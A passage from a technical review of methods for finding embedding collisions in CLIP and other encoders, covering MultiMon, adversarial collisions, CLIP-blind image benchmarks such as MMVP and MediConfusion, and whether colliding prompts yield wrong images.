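| Near synonyms | two words close in meaning | 65.9% | – | 56.1% |
| Intensity | light rain or a downpour | 62.5% | 64.6% | 42.3% |
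| Subject identity | a man or a woman | 62.2% | 81.7% | 48.8% |
| Action or state | a car driving or parked | 41.5% | 59.8% | – |
| Attributes | colour or size | 35.3% | – | 18.4% |
| Homonyms | two senses of one word | 1.2% | 47.9% | – |

GPT-4's success rate averages 71% over its 14 categories. Eleven categories produce collisions more than half the time (12 according to the paper's introduction), and seven do so more than three-quarters of the time. On the five categories that all three language models named, the success rate averages 80.2% for GPT-4, 83.3% for Claude and 69.5% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 found more categories than Claude but did not describe them any better.

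The counts of 14, 11 and 8 are less reliable than they look, because the comparison groups descriptions that don't always match. Claude's entry under "absence or presence" is about missing details, such as whether a sentence mentions an audience, and its entry under "homonyms" is about metaphors and idioms. Some of GPT-4's categories overlap, since a landscape without a river is also a case of negation. "Near synonyms" is an odd category of failure, because words that mean nearly the same should get nearly the same embedding. The list still gives a tester hypotheses in plain language, several of them precise enough to produce new collisions almost every time.

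### What a success measures

In this table, a pair of sentences counts as a success if its cosine similarity is high, whether or not it leads to a wrong image. The search selects pairs by CLIP similarity, and the new pairs are scored the same way. The scores fairly test whether a description generalises from the mined pairs to new ones, but they can't show that the difference between two sentences matters to anyone or that a generator gets it wrong.

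The score also depends heavily on which language model writes the new pairs. Tong and colleagues took seven of GPT-4's descriptions, had each language model write pairs for them, and tested all the pairs on the same CLIP model. With the description of quantifiers, 98.7% of GPT-4's pairs succeeded, compared with 65.8% of Claude's and none of GPT-3.5's. For temporal differences, the rates were 96.2%, 97.0% and 4.2%. For homonyms, only one of GPT-4's 82 pairs succeeded, compared with 51.1% of Claude's.

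Word overlap probably explains much of this. "A bowl with many apples" and "a bowl with few apples" differ by one word, and almost any encoder will place them fairly close together. Many of GPT-4's action pairs differ by more words, as in "a dog barking at the mailman" and "a dog sleeping on the porch". The low score for actions may therefore reflect longer edits rather than CLIP encoding actions better. A fairer comparison between categories would hold the number of changed words fixed.

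MultiMon also does not apply the DistilRoBERTa filter to the new pairs. The researchers considered setting a similarity threshold for them but decided against it, because most of the generated pairs were visually different at every level of DistilRoBERTa similarity. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 pairs by hand and found that about 9% described the same picture in different words, as "a nice house" and "a lovely house" do. The share of false collisions is small, although the two labellers had also built the system.

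Whether two sentences count as different also depends on the type of output. Tong and colleagues note that a wind turbine at rest and one in motion may look identical in a still image but not in a video. Some of GPT-4's pairs, such as "a person gently stroking a cat" and "a person vigorously petting a cat", have the same ambiguity. A tester who works on still images could reasonably discard them.

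### Whether the mined pairs are needed

To check whether GPT-4 could produce these categories from general knowledge alone, the researchers gave it the same prompt without the mined pairs. It produced only two of the 14, homonyms and subtle differences. New pairs written from those descriptions succeeded 4.9% and 53.7% of the time, respectively, an average of 29.3%.

Most of the gap between 29.3% and 71% comes from which categories GPT-4 named. On the same two categories, its descriptions based on mined pairs averaged 43.9%, clearly better for subtle differences but no better for homonyms. The mined pairs mainly helped GPT-4 identify weaknesses it would not otherwise have listed, such as quantifiers and spatial relations.

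This doesn't establish that GPT-4 had no information about those weaknesses. The prompt referred only to "an embedding model", not to CLIP, and earlier benchmarks had shown that CLIP is often insensitive to word order. Prompting GPT-4 directly for CLIP's known faults might have produced better results. The ablation would also be hard to repeat with a current language model, because its training data may well include descriptions of MultiMon's findings.

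### Steering the search

A company that tests one application mainly needs collisions relevant to that application. Tong and colleagues steered the search towards self-driving at two points. In the mining step, they had GPT-3.5 judge whether the difference within each pair was important for self-driving cars, and passed only the relevant pairs to GPT-4. This gave five categories. Negation, temporal differences and spatial relationships had success rates of 100%, differences of degree such as "slowly" and "very slowly" had 96.3%, and attributes of objects had 41.0%. GPT-3.5 judged 98.5% of the new pairs relevant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same classifier had selected the pairs that the categories came from.

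The simpler option is to keep the mining unchanged and add one sentence to the writing prompt, asking for examples relevant to self-driving. With this prompt, the 14 original categories had an average success rate of 74.6%, and GPT-3.5 judged 95.0% of the pairs relevant. One pair contrasts an autonomous vehicle approaching a stop sign with one ignoring it. This method also works for subjects that the corpus can't contain, such as the game Pokémon Go, which was released after both corpora were collected. For that game, the success rate was 66.9% and the relevance rate was 82.5%.

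Steering changes what the collisions are about, but that alone doesn't make them hazards. A car's perception system processes camera images, not captions, so collisions between sentences about stop signs would matter much more to a developer who generates training scenes from text than to one who doesn't.

Tong and colleagues repeated the search with T5 in place of CLIP and found eight categories with an average success rate of 77.3%. New categories included pronouns, where T5 placed sentences about "he" and "they" close together, and times of day, such as sunrise and midnight. The 77.3% isn't directly comparable with CLIP's results because typical cosine values differ between encoders, and the researchers call the 0.88 cut-off model-dependent.

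### The choice of reference model

If DistilRoBERTa gave the two cup sentences a similarity of 0.75, MultiMon would drop them as paraphrases and find no collisions in the toy corpus. Tong and colleagues set the similarity threshold low to keep duplicates out, and they acknowledge that this also excludes many pairs with different meanings.

Negation is a recurring weakness of text-only encoders. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses SONAR, a sentence encoder, to compare a long sentence about grants that "may be available" with a version saying they "may very well be available", and reports a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two raises the similarity to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) plots how similar a sentence is to its negation and to lightly altered versions of itself. With FastText, an older method based on word vectors, the negations were closer to the original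 than the light alterations were. Another encoder in the study separated the two groups well, so the weakness varies between reference models.

Neither study tested DistilRoBERTa, and MultiMon did find negation, with the highest success rate of all. Even if a reference model drops most of the pairs in a category, the search can still find that category as long as enough pairs fall below the threshold to show the pattern. The main risk is a difference that both encoders consistently ignore, because it produces no candidates and nothing in the output shows that it is missing.

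*Sentence Smith* (2025) offers a way to look for these gaps in advance. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one element, for instance by adding a negation, and generates a new sentence from the altered graph. The paper uses the results to test text encoders on fine distinctions. A tester could run a candidate reference model on pairs of original and altered sentences to see which kinds of change leave their similarity above 0.7. The software that converts between sentences and graphs limits the quality of the pairs, and the paper reports some awkward wording in its output.

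The opposite error, mistaking a paraphrase for a collision, is a particular risk with COCO. The collection has about five captions per photograph, so its 616,767 captions include roughly 1.2 million pairs that describe the same picture. "A surfer riding a wave" and "a man on a board in the ocean" could be one such pair. CLIP should embed them similarly because both describe one image, but a text-only encoder has no access to the picture and may well score their similarity below 0.7. It is unknown how many of the 2.1 million reported collisions are pairs like this. Dropping pairs that share a photograph would remove them, but MultiMon's published algorithm doesn't include that check.

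### The limits of the corpus

MultiMon can find a collision only if the corpus contains both sentences. Temporal differences turned up only in COCO, and numerical differences only in SNLI. Both searches used the same encoder, so the different results reflect the sentences available and perhaps chance variation in the language models' three answers. Tong and colleagues recommend using diverse corpora or combining several.

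The corpus search may be weakest for some of the distinctions that CLIP represents worst. If people rarely write both versions of a sentence, CLIP's training data has few examples that teach the difference, and a corpus of ordinary captions is also unlikely to contain the pair. The writing step can produce sentences that the corpus lacks, but it only partly makes up for this because it needs a category to start from.

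A larger corpus helps, but it may also contain a higher proportion of paraphrases. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) measures how close each document in a collection lies to its nearest neighbour. As the collection grew, the rate of near-duplicates first followed a predictable scaling law and then increased much faster. The paper calls these matches "semantic collisions", meaning texts that say the same thing, which is the reverse of how this report uses "collision". If sentences behave like documents in this respect, paraphrases will take up more of the top of the CLIP ranking as the corpus grows, and the result will depend increasingly on the reference model.

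The best corpus is probably the prompts that users type into image generators, which only the companies hosting the generators can access. Tong and colleagues argue that this gives developers an advantage over attackers, who have to rely on public text. Fixing collisions between real prompts would also be more useful than fixing collisions between photo captions.

### Constructing collisions instead of finding them

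An optimiser can also construct colliding sentences that no one has written. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) starts from a given text $x$ and constructs an unrelated text $c$ that a language-processing model scores as similar to $x$. The method needs full access to the model's weights. Each position in $c$ begins as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, which makes the similarity score $S(x,c)$ a smooth function of the mixture weights. Gradient ascent adjusts the mixture weights to raise the score, a search then replaces each mixture with an actual word, and the two steps alternate until the score stops rising. To keep the texts unrelated, the method bans the content words of $x$ and between 500 and 2,000 other words that the model scores as closest to $x$.

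The results collide but are seldom sentences. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, one constructed text begins "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem", and the target model was at least 99% confident that it was a paraphrase. A second version of the method trades some similarity for fluency by maximising

$$(1-\beta)\,S(x,c) + \beta \log P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the text and $\beta$ sets the balance. The case most like CLIP is a system that picks a reply in a chat by comparing pooled embeddings. The unconstrained texts ranked first among the candidate replies 99.8% of the time, and the more fluent ones 86.0%.

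Tong and colleagues suggest that constructed pairs could replace MultiMon's mining step. That would remove the dependence on a corpus, but I expect the next step would work less well, because a language model can't easily categorize a string of unrelated words. Users also don't type such strings into image generators.

Constructed texts also depend on the weights of the model they were built for. Song and colleagues found that 64.5% of their unconstrained collisions still worked on a copy of the same model fine-tuned with a different random seed, but none worked on RoBERTa, which was pretrained separately.

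Language models can write deceptive sentences that are fluent from the start. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called MAC (Multimodal Adversarial Compositionality), in which a language model changes a few words of an image's true caption so that it no longer fits the image but CLIP still scores it higher than the original. For a photograph of a baby on a bed reaching for laptop keys, one altered caption has the baby "accidentally typing an email". CLIP gave it a similarity of 0.37 with the image, against 0.34 for the true caption.

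An altered caption has to meet four conditions to count as a success:

- CLIP gives it a higher similarity with the image than the true caption.
- Three language-inference models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, agree that it doesn't follow from the true caption.
- The number of word changes is less than half the average caption length.
- It obeys the rules in the prompt, which forbid simple negation.

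Ahn and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, to write the captions. They fine-tuned it on its own successful captions, and in the final version they chose training examples that kept the edits varied. The table gives results for CLIP on COCO images.

| Method | CLIP prefers the altered caption | All four conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per caption | 28.5% | 6.9% |
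| Best of four attempts | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| Best of four, after fine-tuning | 43.1% | 34.6% |
| Best of four, final version | 47.9% | 42.1% |

In the first row, three-quarters of the captions that fooled CLIP failed at least one of the other conditions. MultiMon's success rate doesn't include comparable checks, which is a reason to treat it as an upper limit on the share of useful pairs. The inference models could also improve MultiMon's mining. Because they process both sentences together, they would be far too slow for 190 billion pairs, but they could easily check the few thousand with the highest CLIP similarity. MultiMon could then raise DistilRoBERTa's threshold and lose fewer real collisions. The check is imperfect, because a caption that doesn't follow from another may still be true of the same picture, as when a woman's umbrella is both pink and broken.

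MAC and MultiMon also measure different things. MAC needs an image for every caption, and it detects when CLIP scores an altered caption above the true one. This can happen even when the two captions' embeddings are not close, and CLIP may rank the captions correctly even when their embeddings nearly coincide. The closeness of the embeddings is more relevant for predicting what an image generator will do with a prompt, and MAC doesn't report it.

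Captions that Ahn and colleagues selected against CLIP also worked on other encoders. The success rates were 29.4% on SigLIP, 25.4% on NegCLIP (a version of CLIP trained to detect changes in word order) and 19.8% on BLIP, another image-text model. Song and colleagues' constructed texts did not transfer to RoBERTa at all. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that fluent sentences with small changes expose weaknesses that several encoders share, while optimised gibberish exploits the weights of a single encoder.

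## Searching image collections for colliding images

*Eyes Wide Shut?*, a later paper by MultiMon co-author Shengbang Tong and other colleagues, applies the idea to photographs. It searches for pairs of images that CLIP embeds almost alike but a second encoder embeds differently. People then write a question about what differs between the two images. Later projects have run versions of this search on X-rays, satellite images and video, usually with different similarity cut-offs and with a language model doing some of the work that people did originally.

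### CLIP-blind pairs

The photographs come from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web images selected for their looks. Each one goes through CLIP's ViT-L/14 and through DINOv2's ViT-L/14, a vision-only encoder. Two images $x$ and $x'$ form a CLIP-blind pair if

$$\cos_{\text{CLIP}}(x,x') > 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos_{\text{DINOv2}}(x,x') < 0.6$$

A similarity of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, and 0.95 to about 18 degrees. The image search returns every pair that meets both conditions, which in a small collection might be none. MultiMon instead ranks its results and returns a fixed number of them.

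*Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a sense of how strict the 0.95 threshold is. It used a higher-resolution version of the same CLIP encoder to embed 2,000 images, each in eight variants that differed in compression, brightness, contrast, colour balance and cropping. Variants of the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.974, though the average was 0.893 for the image whose variants differed most. Two photographs in a CLIP-blind pair are therefore roughly as close as lightly edited copies of a single photograph, and closer than some copies are. The search needs a reference model because web collections contain many such copies, and a search on CLIP similarity alone would return them along with the real collisions.

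### DINOv2 as the reference model

DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, learns from images without captions, so a detail that captions seldom mention can still shape the embedding. The network learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image, and to predict the features of hidden patches from the rest of the image. A second encoder trained on captions would be a poor reference, because it would probably neglect the direction a dog faces for the same reason CLIP does.

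DINOv2 also misses some differences between images. Its training randomly mirrors crops and alters their colours, which encourages the network to ignore both changes. A photograph and its mirror image would therefore probably have a DINOv2 similarity well above 0.6, and the search would drop them as duplicates, even though a question about left and right has opposite answers for the two. The orientation pairs that the search keeps are likely to differ in other ways too, such as the background or the dog itself.

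The reference model can also err in the other direction, since two images may have a low DINOv2 similarity only because they show the same kind of dog in different gardens. People discard such pairs when they write the questions. Human review can't correct the opposite error, because nobody sees the pairs that DINOv2 wrongly rejected.

### Turning pairs into questions

The search produced MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), a benchmark of 150 CLIP-blind pairs and 300 questions. For each pair, the researchers looked for a visible detail that CLIP seemed to have missed and wrote a simple two-option question about it, with a different right answer for each image. A vision-language model receives each image in a separate conversation and is scored on pair accuracy.

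To check that the questions were easy, four volunteers answered all 300 in random order and got 95.7% right on average. This is accuracy on single questions, but models are scored on pairs. Human pair accuracy lies between 91.4%, if every error fell in a different pair, and 95.7%, if errors always came two to a pair.

Choosing MMVP's questions by hand keeps them clear, but it limits the benchmark to differences that its builders noticed and could phrase as a choice between two options. Differences in texture or lighting are harder to ask about and might be just as common among the raw pairs.

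### The nine patterns

GPT-4 then sorted the questions. It received the questions and answer options without the images, was asked for general patterns that an image embedding model struggles with, and named nine patterns. In the table, the dog and flag examples come from the paper, and the others are invented to illustrate its descriptions.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Is the dog facing left or right? |
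| Presence of specific features | Does the cup have a handle? |
| State and condition | Is the flag blowing in the wind? |
| Quantity and count | Are there two birds or three? |
| Positional and relational context | Is the cat in front of the box or behind it? |
| Colour and appearance | Is the car's roof red or white? |
| Structural and physical characteristics | Are the chair's legs straight or curved? |
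| Text | Is there a number on the door? |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Is the photograph taken from above or from the side? |

These patterns have weaker support than MultiMon's categories, which the researchers tested on newly written pairs. GPT-4 produced the patterns by summarising questions that people had already written, and no step tested whether CLIP confuses new images that fit them. The patterns describe MMVP well, but how well they describe CLIP depends on how representative the 150 pairs are.

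A companion benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests CLIP-style encoders directly. The researchers rewrote a subset of the questions as short descriptions and added a few more until each pattern had 15 pairs, 135 in all. An encoder gets a pair right if it matches both images to their descriptions. Each pair changes a pattern's score by 6.7 percentage points. At a score of 20%, the standard error is about 10 points, so small gaps between patterns are weak evidence of a real difference.

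Comparing encoders on these pairs is also a problem because, as *un²CLIP* (2025) points out, the pairs were collected adversarially against the original CLIP. An encoder with just as many blind spots in different places would do better than CLIP, because the pairs were not selected from its own collisions. Some of the advantage that newer encoders have on MMVP-VLM may come from this selection. Repeating the search with each encoder's embeddings would test this.

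### Fourteen faults from nearest neighbours

Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024), in *Unveiling Glitches*, did not use fixed cut-offs. For every photograph in Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 photographs with five captions each, they retrieved the ten most similar images according to CLIP and the ten most similar according to DINOv2. Where the two lists differed, they gave GPT-3.5 the longest caption of each image and asked, in a prompt much like MultiMon's, what kinds of difference the embedding had failed to capture.

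Ranking neighbours has an advantage over a cut-off because it gives equal weight to distinctive and generic photographs. But in a collection of 8,000 images, the tenth-nearest neighbour may be far away, so a disagreement about which image ranks tenth doesn't show that two images collide. GPT-3.5 also compared only captions, so it could not report differences that the captions didn't mention.

In a second test, Ranjan and colleagues applied six kinds of alteration to the photographs, including greyscale, rotation and mirroring. They recorded the ten captions that CLIP scored highest before and after, from a pool of up to 50 similar ones, and inspected 100 images by hand for each alteration. From both tests they drew up a list of 14 faults:

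- direction of movement or position of objects
- colour
- size and number
- inattention to details
- action versus stillness
- activities and positions of people
- facial expressions
- gender roles and activities
- interactions between objects
- cultural cues
- confusion between objects
- confusion between kinds of vehicle or animal
- water where there is none
- wrong geographic context

The first four overlap with MMVP's patterns. Many of the others concern people and events, probably because Flickr8k mostly shows such scenes. The alterations may have caused some of the errors. For example, mirroring a photograph of a man with a sign also reversed the lettering, and captions about water became common after a distortion that makes pictures look wavy. Ranjan and colleagues illustrate the faults with examples but don't report how often any of them occurs. The list is a good source of hypotheses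 to test on new images, but it doesn't establish 14 separate weaknesses.

### Medical, satellite and video collections

*MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) searched for collisions among radiology images. *A Vision Centric Remote Sensing Benchmark* (Adejumo, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) searched satellite and aerial images to build a benchmark called RSMMVP. *VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) adapted the search to video clips. All three kept DINOv2 as the reference model.

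| Benchmark | Similarity in the tested encoder | DINOv2 similarity | Who wrote the questions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | CLIP, above 0.95 | below 0.6 | the researchers | 150 pairs, 300 questions |
| RSMMVP | CLIP, above 0.95 | below 0.6 | the researchers | 95 pairs, 300 questions |
| MediConfusion | BiomedCLIP, at least 0.9 | at most 0.75 | GPT-4, then a radiologist | 176 pairs, 352 questions |
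| VidHalluc | CLIP/SigLIP, above 0.9 | below 0.6 | a program, then nine people | 5,002 videos, 9,295 questions |

Sepehri and colleagues give two reasons for departing from MMVP's method. Ordinary CLIP has had little training on medical images, and only radiologists are qualified to describe how two scans differ, which would make hand-written questions too expensive. So they searched with BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style encoder trained on images and captions from biomedical papers. They expected any pair that confuses BiomedCLIP to also confuse CLIP. This is plausible, but the two encoders could easily confuse different pairs.

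The images came from ROCO, a set of about 80,000 radiology images with captions. After dropping images with captions shorter than 100 characters, the researchers gave GPT-4 both captions of a pair and asked for a question with different answers for the two images. A radiologist rated every question from 1 to 10 for correctness, clinical relevance and language, and the researchers kept a pair only if both of its questions scored at least 5. GPT-4 and the radiologist then grouped the differences into four patterns: normal anatomy versus disease, bright or dark regions in lesions, blood vessel conditions, and devices such as stents.

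Of the 13 vision-language models that Sepehri and colleagues tested, 12 had a pair accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 29.5%. The most informative result comes from RadFM, a radiology model that doesn't use a CLIP-style image encoder, so a collision in BiomedCLIP can't directly cause its failures. It still gave the same answer to both images in more than 80% of the pairs, and its pair accuracy was 5.7% at best. Sepehri and colleagues suspect that RadFM's own encoder confuses the same images, but the model may instead lack the medical knowledge. A model that can't recognise a stent may give the same answer about two scans even if its encoder distinguishes them. Testing the models on random pairs of scans, with the same kind of questions, would help to separate these explanations.

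The satellite benchmark follows MMVP more closely. Adejumo and colleagues applied the same encoders and cut-offs to images from the training data of GeoChat, a vision-language model for satellite pictures. They wrote more than one question for some pairs, so the 95 pairs yield 300 questions. They also had people try the questions and rewrote those that several participants got wrong, until the remaining errors no longer fell on the same questions. Six participants reached 91.7%. This figure partly reflects the revisions, so it isn't an independent measure of how easy satellite images are to read.

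GPT-4o sorted these questions into six patterns: detecting and classifying objects (29.3%), spatial relationships (26%), counting (19.3%), orientation (14%), colour (8%) and comparisons of size or distance (2%). MMVP's patterns for text and viewpoint don't appear, which makes sense because all the pictures were taken from above. As with MMVP, the percentages reflect what people chose to ask about, not how often CLIP misses each kind of difference.

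For video, *VidHalluc* averages the features of a clip before comparing it with others, and an average doesn't depend on the order of the frames. A clip of someone opening a door and the same clip played backwards would have identical averages in both CLIP and DINOv2. The search would reject this pair because it requires the reference model's features to differ. It can find clips that show different actions in similar settings, but not clips that differ only in the order of events. The benchmark does include questions about order, but it makes them by joining two consecutive clips and asking which action came first.

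For two of its three source datasets, VidHalluc compares only segments of the same video, which share a setting and often the same people, so similar clips with different actions are easy to find. GPT-4 matched each clip to the actions in its captions, and four people removed pairs with no clear action, several actions or the same action in both clips. A program then generated 9,295 questions, and nine people corrected 1,045 of them, about one in nine.

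### Mismatched captions as a search rule

*NaturalBench* (2024) selects pairs by comparing images with captions, so it needs no similarity cut-off and no DINOv2. Take two images $i_0$ and $i_1$ with their captions $t_0$ and $t_1$, and let $S$ be the similarity that an encoder gives to an image and a caption. The search keeps the pair if any wrong combination scores higher than any right one:

$$\min\bigl(S(i_0,t_0),\,S(i_1,t_1)\bigr) < \max\bigl(S(i_0,t_1),\,S(i_1,t_0)\bigr)$$

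Two images with identical embeddings always meet this condition unless the scores tie, because both are closer to the same caption, which belongs to only one of them. But a pair can also meet it when the embeddings are far apart, for instance if one caption is so vague that it scores low even with its own image. So only some of the matching errors that NaturalBench finds are collisions between images. They are all errors that CLIP actually makes, though, which a high similarity between two images doesn't guarantee.

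For the first part of the benchmark, the researchers searched Flickr30K, a larger collection of captioned photographs. They kept pairs that both an OpenCLIP encoder and BLIP-2, another image-text model, mismatched. ChatGPT wrote questions from the two captions, and the researchers kept a question only if two annotators independently agreed on the answer. Each item in the final benchmark groups two images with two questions, and a model scores only if it answers all four image-question combinations correctly. Guessing would score 6.3%, people scored 92.1%, and the best model in the study, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, scored 55.1%.

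NaturalBench also includes a control that *Eyes Wide Shut?* lacks. The researchers had GPT-4 write questions for random pairs from the same collection and tested the same models on them. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA, got 86.0% of the random groups right and 15.9% of the mismatched ones. GPT-4o got 72.5% and 38.3%. Selecting pairs by CLIP's errors produces much harder questions.

The control does not show how much of the difficulty is specific to CLIP. Mismatched images resemble each other more than random ones do, and similar scenes are harder for any system to tell apart. A stricter control would use equally similar pairs that CLIP matches correctly. If models did well on those pairs, the case that CLIP's errors predict theirs would be much stronger.

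A CLIP-blind pair has similar embeddings in one encoder and different embeddings in another, so it is easy to describe these benchmarks backwards. NaturalBench's appendix describes MMVP's pairs as close in DINO's feature space, but the search requires them to be far apart there. *DoubleTake* (2026), which uses MediConfusion to test a newer method for medical images, calls MediConfusion's pairs visually similar, but Sepehri and colleagues selected them for looking clearly different.

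### Cut-offs and frequency

A cut-off of 0.95 can be stricter in one collection than in another. Satellite images are all views from above, and ordinary CLIP was probably trained on few of them, so they may lie closer together in its embedding space than holiday photographs do. If so, the same cut-off admits more ordinary pairs in RSMMVP than in MMVP. The higher DINOv2 limit in MediConfusion may reflect similar crowding, since X-rays and scans are mostly grey images of a few body parts. VidHalluc applies a limit of 0.9 to both CLIP and SigLIP, although the two encoders' similarity scores may not be on the same scale. LazyBench, a later benchmark, uses a window from 0.96 to 0.99, and the upper limit would help exclude near-identical copies.

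*VectorEdits* (2025) measured this variation in 30 collections of vector graphics while looking for pairs that could serve as the "before" and "after" of an edit. The researchers went through each collection from the most similar pair downwards and noted the similarity at which pairs stopped being useful. This cutoff varied least between collections when similarity was measured with CLIP, and more when it was measured with DINOv2, tags or captions, or pixel differences. The task was different from a search for collisions, but the result suggests that DINOv2's fixed limit of 0.6 may transfer less well between collections than CLIP's limit.

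A cut-off based on rank would transfer better between encoders. A tester could draw random pairs from the collection and set each encoder's cut-off at the similarity that only one pair in 100,000 exceeds. The number would differ between CLIP and SigLIP, but it would be equally strict for both.

Sampling random pairs would also show how common these collisions are. MMVP's 150 pairs prove that collisions exist, but they are compatible with almost any frequency. *Eyes Wide Shut?* doesn't report how many pairs met the two conditions or how many the researchers rejected, and even a very low rate could have produced enough pairs for the benchmark. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images alone form about 820 billion pairs, so if one pair in a billion were CLIP-blind, the search would return about 820 of them.

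NaturalBench does report how many candidate pairs remained after checking. On Flickr30K, annotators kept 1,200 of about 2,000 mismatched pairs. They removed the rest because a caption fitted both images, so CLIP had often made no error. They kept 1,000 of 3,300 pairs on DOCCI, which has long, detailed captions, and only 400 of 2,400 on a multilingual collection. A raw count of candidates would therefore overstate the number of usable pairs by a factor of 1.7 to 6, depending on the collection.

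## Whether colliding prompts produce wrong images

Tong and colleagues tested MultiMon's predictions by generating images for 200 pairs of prompts. MultiMon's pairs failed about four times as often as baseline pairs, which is the main evidence that collisions in CLIP's text encoder predict errors in image generators. It is less clear how much of the gap the collisions cause, because generators that don't depend on CLIP make many of the same mistakes.

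### The test on four image generators

The researchers took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline without a collision search. For the baseline, they drew random pairs of COCO captions and kept the other steps the same, so a language model still named categories of failure and wrote new pairs. One baseline pair was "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall".

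The researchers randomly assigned each pair to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or to Midjourney 5.1. Two of them labelled all 400 images without knowing which set a pair belonged to. For each image, they saw both prompts and chose the one that matched, or neither. A pair failed if either of its images was labelled with the wrong prompt or "neither".

By this rule, 80% of the MultiMon pairs and 20.5% of the baseline pairs failed. The researchers pooled the two annotators' labels, so 20.5% is presumably 41 failures in 200 judgements of 100 pairs. They don't report how often the annotators agreed. The standard error on each rate is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

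A pair fails if either image is wrong, so the share of wrong images can be lower than the share of failed pairs. If a share $q$ of images is wrong and errors within a pair are independent, a pair fails with probability $1-(1-q)^2$. Given the two failure rates, 55% of MultiMon's images and 11% of the baseline's would then be wrong. Without independence, MultiMon's share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

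A complete collision would produce a similar failure rate. If no picture suits both prompts, the generator can get both right in at most 25% of pairs, so at least 75% fail. But a generator that receives clearly different embeddings and is bad at these prompts could also fail on 80% of pairs.

Some of the failures may come from the labelling. An annotator has to guess when a picture fits both prompts, and a pair fails 75% of the time when the annotator guesses on both images. If the researchers kept the roughly 9% of pairs whose prompts describe the same picture, guesses on them could account for about 7 of the 80 percentage points.

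The baseline also differs from MultiMon in ways other than the collision search. The two landscape prompts both describe ordinary scenes, whereas many MultiMon pairs include one prompt that describes something unusual, such as a customer serving a waiter or a forest with no trees. A fairer control would keep the categories and sentence patterns fixed and vary only the CLIP similarity.

The paper reports only the total across generators. Separate results for each would also have helped show whether collisions cause the errors. If they do, a generator should fail most often on pairs that collide in its own encoder, and the encoders differ: Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's own text encoder, while 2.1 uses an OpenCLIP encoder with different weights. With about 25 MultiMon pairs per generator, though, only a large difference would have been visible.

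### Failure rate and CLIP similarity

Tong and colleagues grouped the labelled examples by CLIP similarity and plotted the failure rate in each interval. The rate rose almost steadily, with a jump at 0.88, where about 65% of pairs failed, so they chose 0.88 as the cut-off for MultiMon's success rates. Two vectors at that similarity are 28 degrees apart, so a pair can count as a success without having nearly identical embeddings.

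The 65% figure is less precise than it looks, because the main text describes it as the share of pairs that fail and the appendix as the share of individual examples within those pairs. If 65% of individual images were wrong and the errors were independent, about 88% of pairs would contain at least one wrong image. The researchers also chose the cut-off on the same small sample that produced the curve.

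Similarity also varies by category. GPT-4's pairs for negation and for quantifiers both have an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for attributes and 0.76 for homonyms. If generators handle negation badly for reasons unrelated to CLIP, the failure rate will still rise with similarity, because negation pairs mostly have high similarity. Plotting the curve separately for each category would show whether similarity has an effect apart from category.

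Embedding similarity is still useful for deciding which prompts to check first. But generators may differ in how well they use small differences between embeddings, so a tester would need to recalibrate the similarity cut-off for each generator.

### Other outputs and other encoders

The researchers also tried MultiMon's prompts on VideoFusion, an open text-to-video system, and Shap-E, which generates 3D objects from text. VideoFusion produced a spinning turbine for "a wind turbine at rest", and a car that failed to stop at a red light. Shap-E put eight chairs around a table instead of four. The researchers ran both prompts of each pair and chose an incorrect output to present, so these examples show that the errors occur but not that they are common. They also found weaknesses in a commercial image generator's content filter.

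To see whether the failures depend on CLIP, Tong and colleagues tested two systems with other encoders. DeepFloyd encodes prompts with T5, and DALL-E 3 uses an encoder that OpenAI has not published. They used the 27 prompts from the figures of the paper's first version, which predates DALL-E 3, and reported failure rates of 70.8% on DeepFloyd and 69.3% on DALL-E 3.

Neither percentage can come from judging each of the 27 prompts once, since 19 failures would be 70.4% and 18 would be 66.7%. The appendix lists the prompts but not the number of images per prompt. If every prompt had the same number, DeepFloyd's figure would require at least eight images per prompt and DALL-E 3's at least seven. The percentages may well be averages over many images, but the paper doesn't explain them.

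The choice of prompts matters more. The figures showed prompts on which other generators had already failed, and this test had no baseline. Many of the prompts also ask for the less common version of a scene, such as "a woman proposing to a man" or "a kitchen without refrigerator". A generator that tends to draw the most common version would get these wrong whatever its encoder. So the 70% result shows that prompts chosen for being hard remain hard for other systems, but it doesn't estimate how often CLIP collisions in general lead to wrong images.

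Tong and colleagues suggest that the encoders share blind spots because of gaps in their training data. This is plausible, since CLIP and T5 both learned from web text, which rarely spells out some distinctions. But the transfer result could also come from the image generators, which learn from captions too. If captions seldom mention that a kitchen has no refrigerator, the network that produces the image has few such examples to learn from, and may get these prompts wrong even if the encoder represents them well.

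MultiMon's search on T5 offers a better way to test whether collisions cause errors or the prompts are simply hard for every generator. Confusions about negation, homonyms and semantic roles appeared in both CLIP and T5, as expected if the encoders share weaknesses. Confusions about pronouns and times of day appeared only in T5. If collisions cause errors, prompts of those two kinds should fail on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, but not on a CLIP-based generator. If the prompts are hard for every generator, they should fail on both.

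Tong and colleagues show examples in which DeepFloyd fails and Stable Diffusion XL succeeds. DeepFloyd's errors include its images for "they are changing tires" and "a playground full of kids in the evening". These examples are the most direct support for the collision account, but they are a few selected images. A convincing test would use many pairs of prompts that collide in only one of the encoders and compare both generators' images for every pair.

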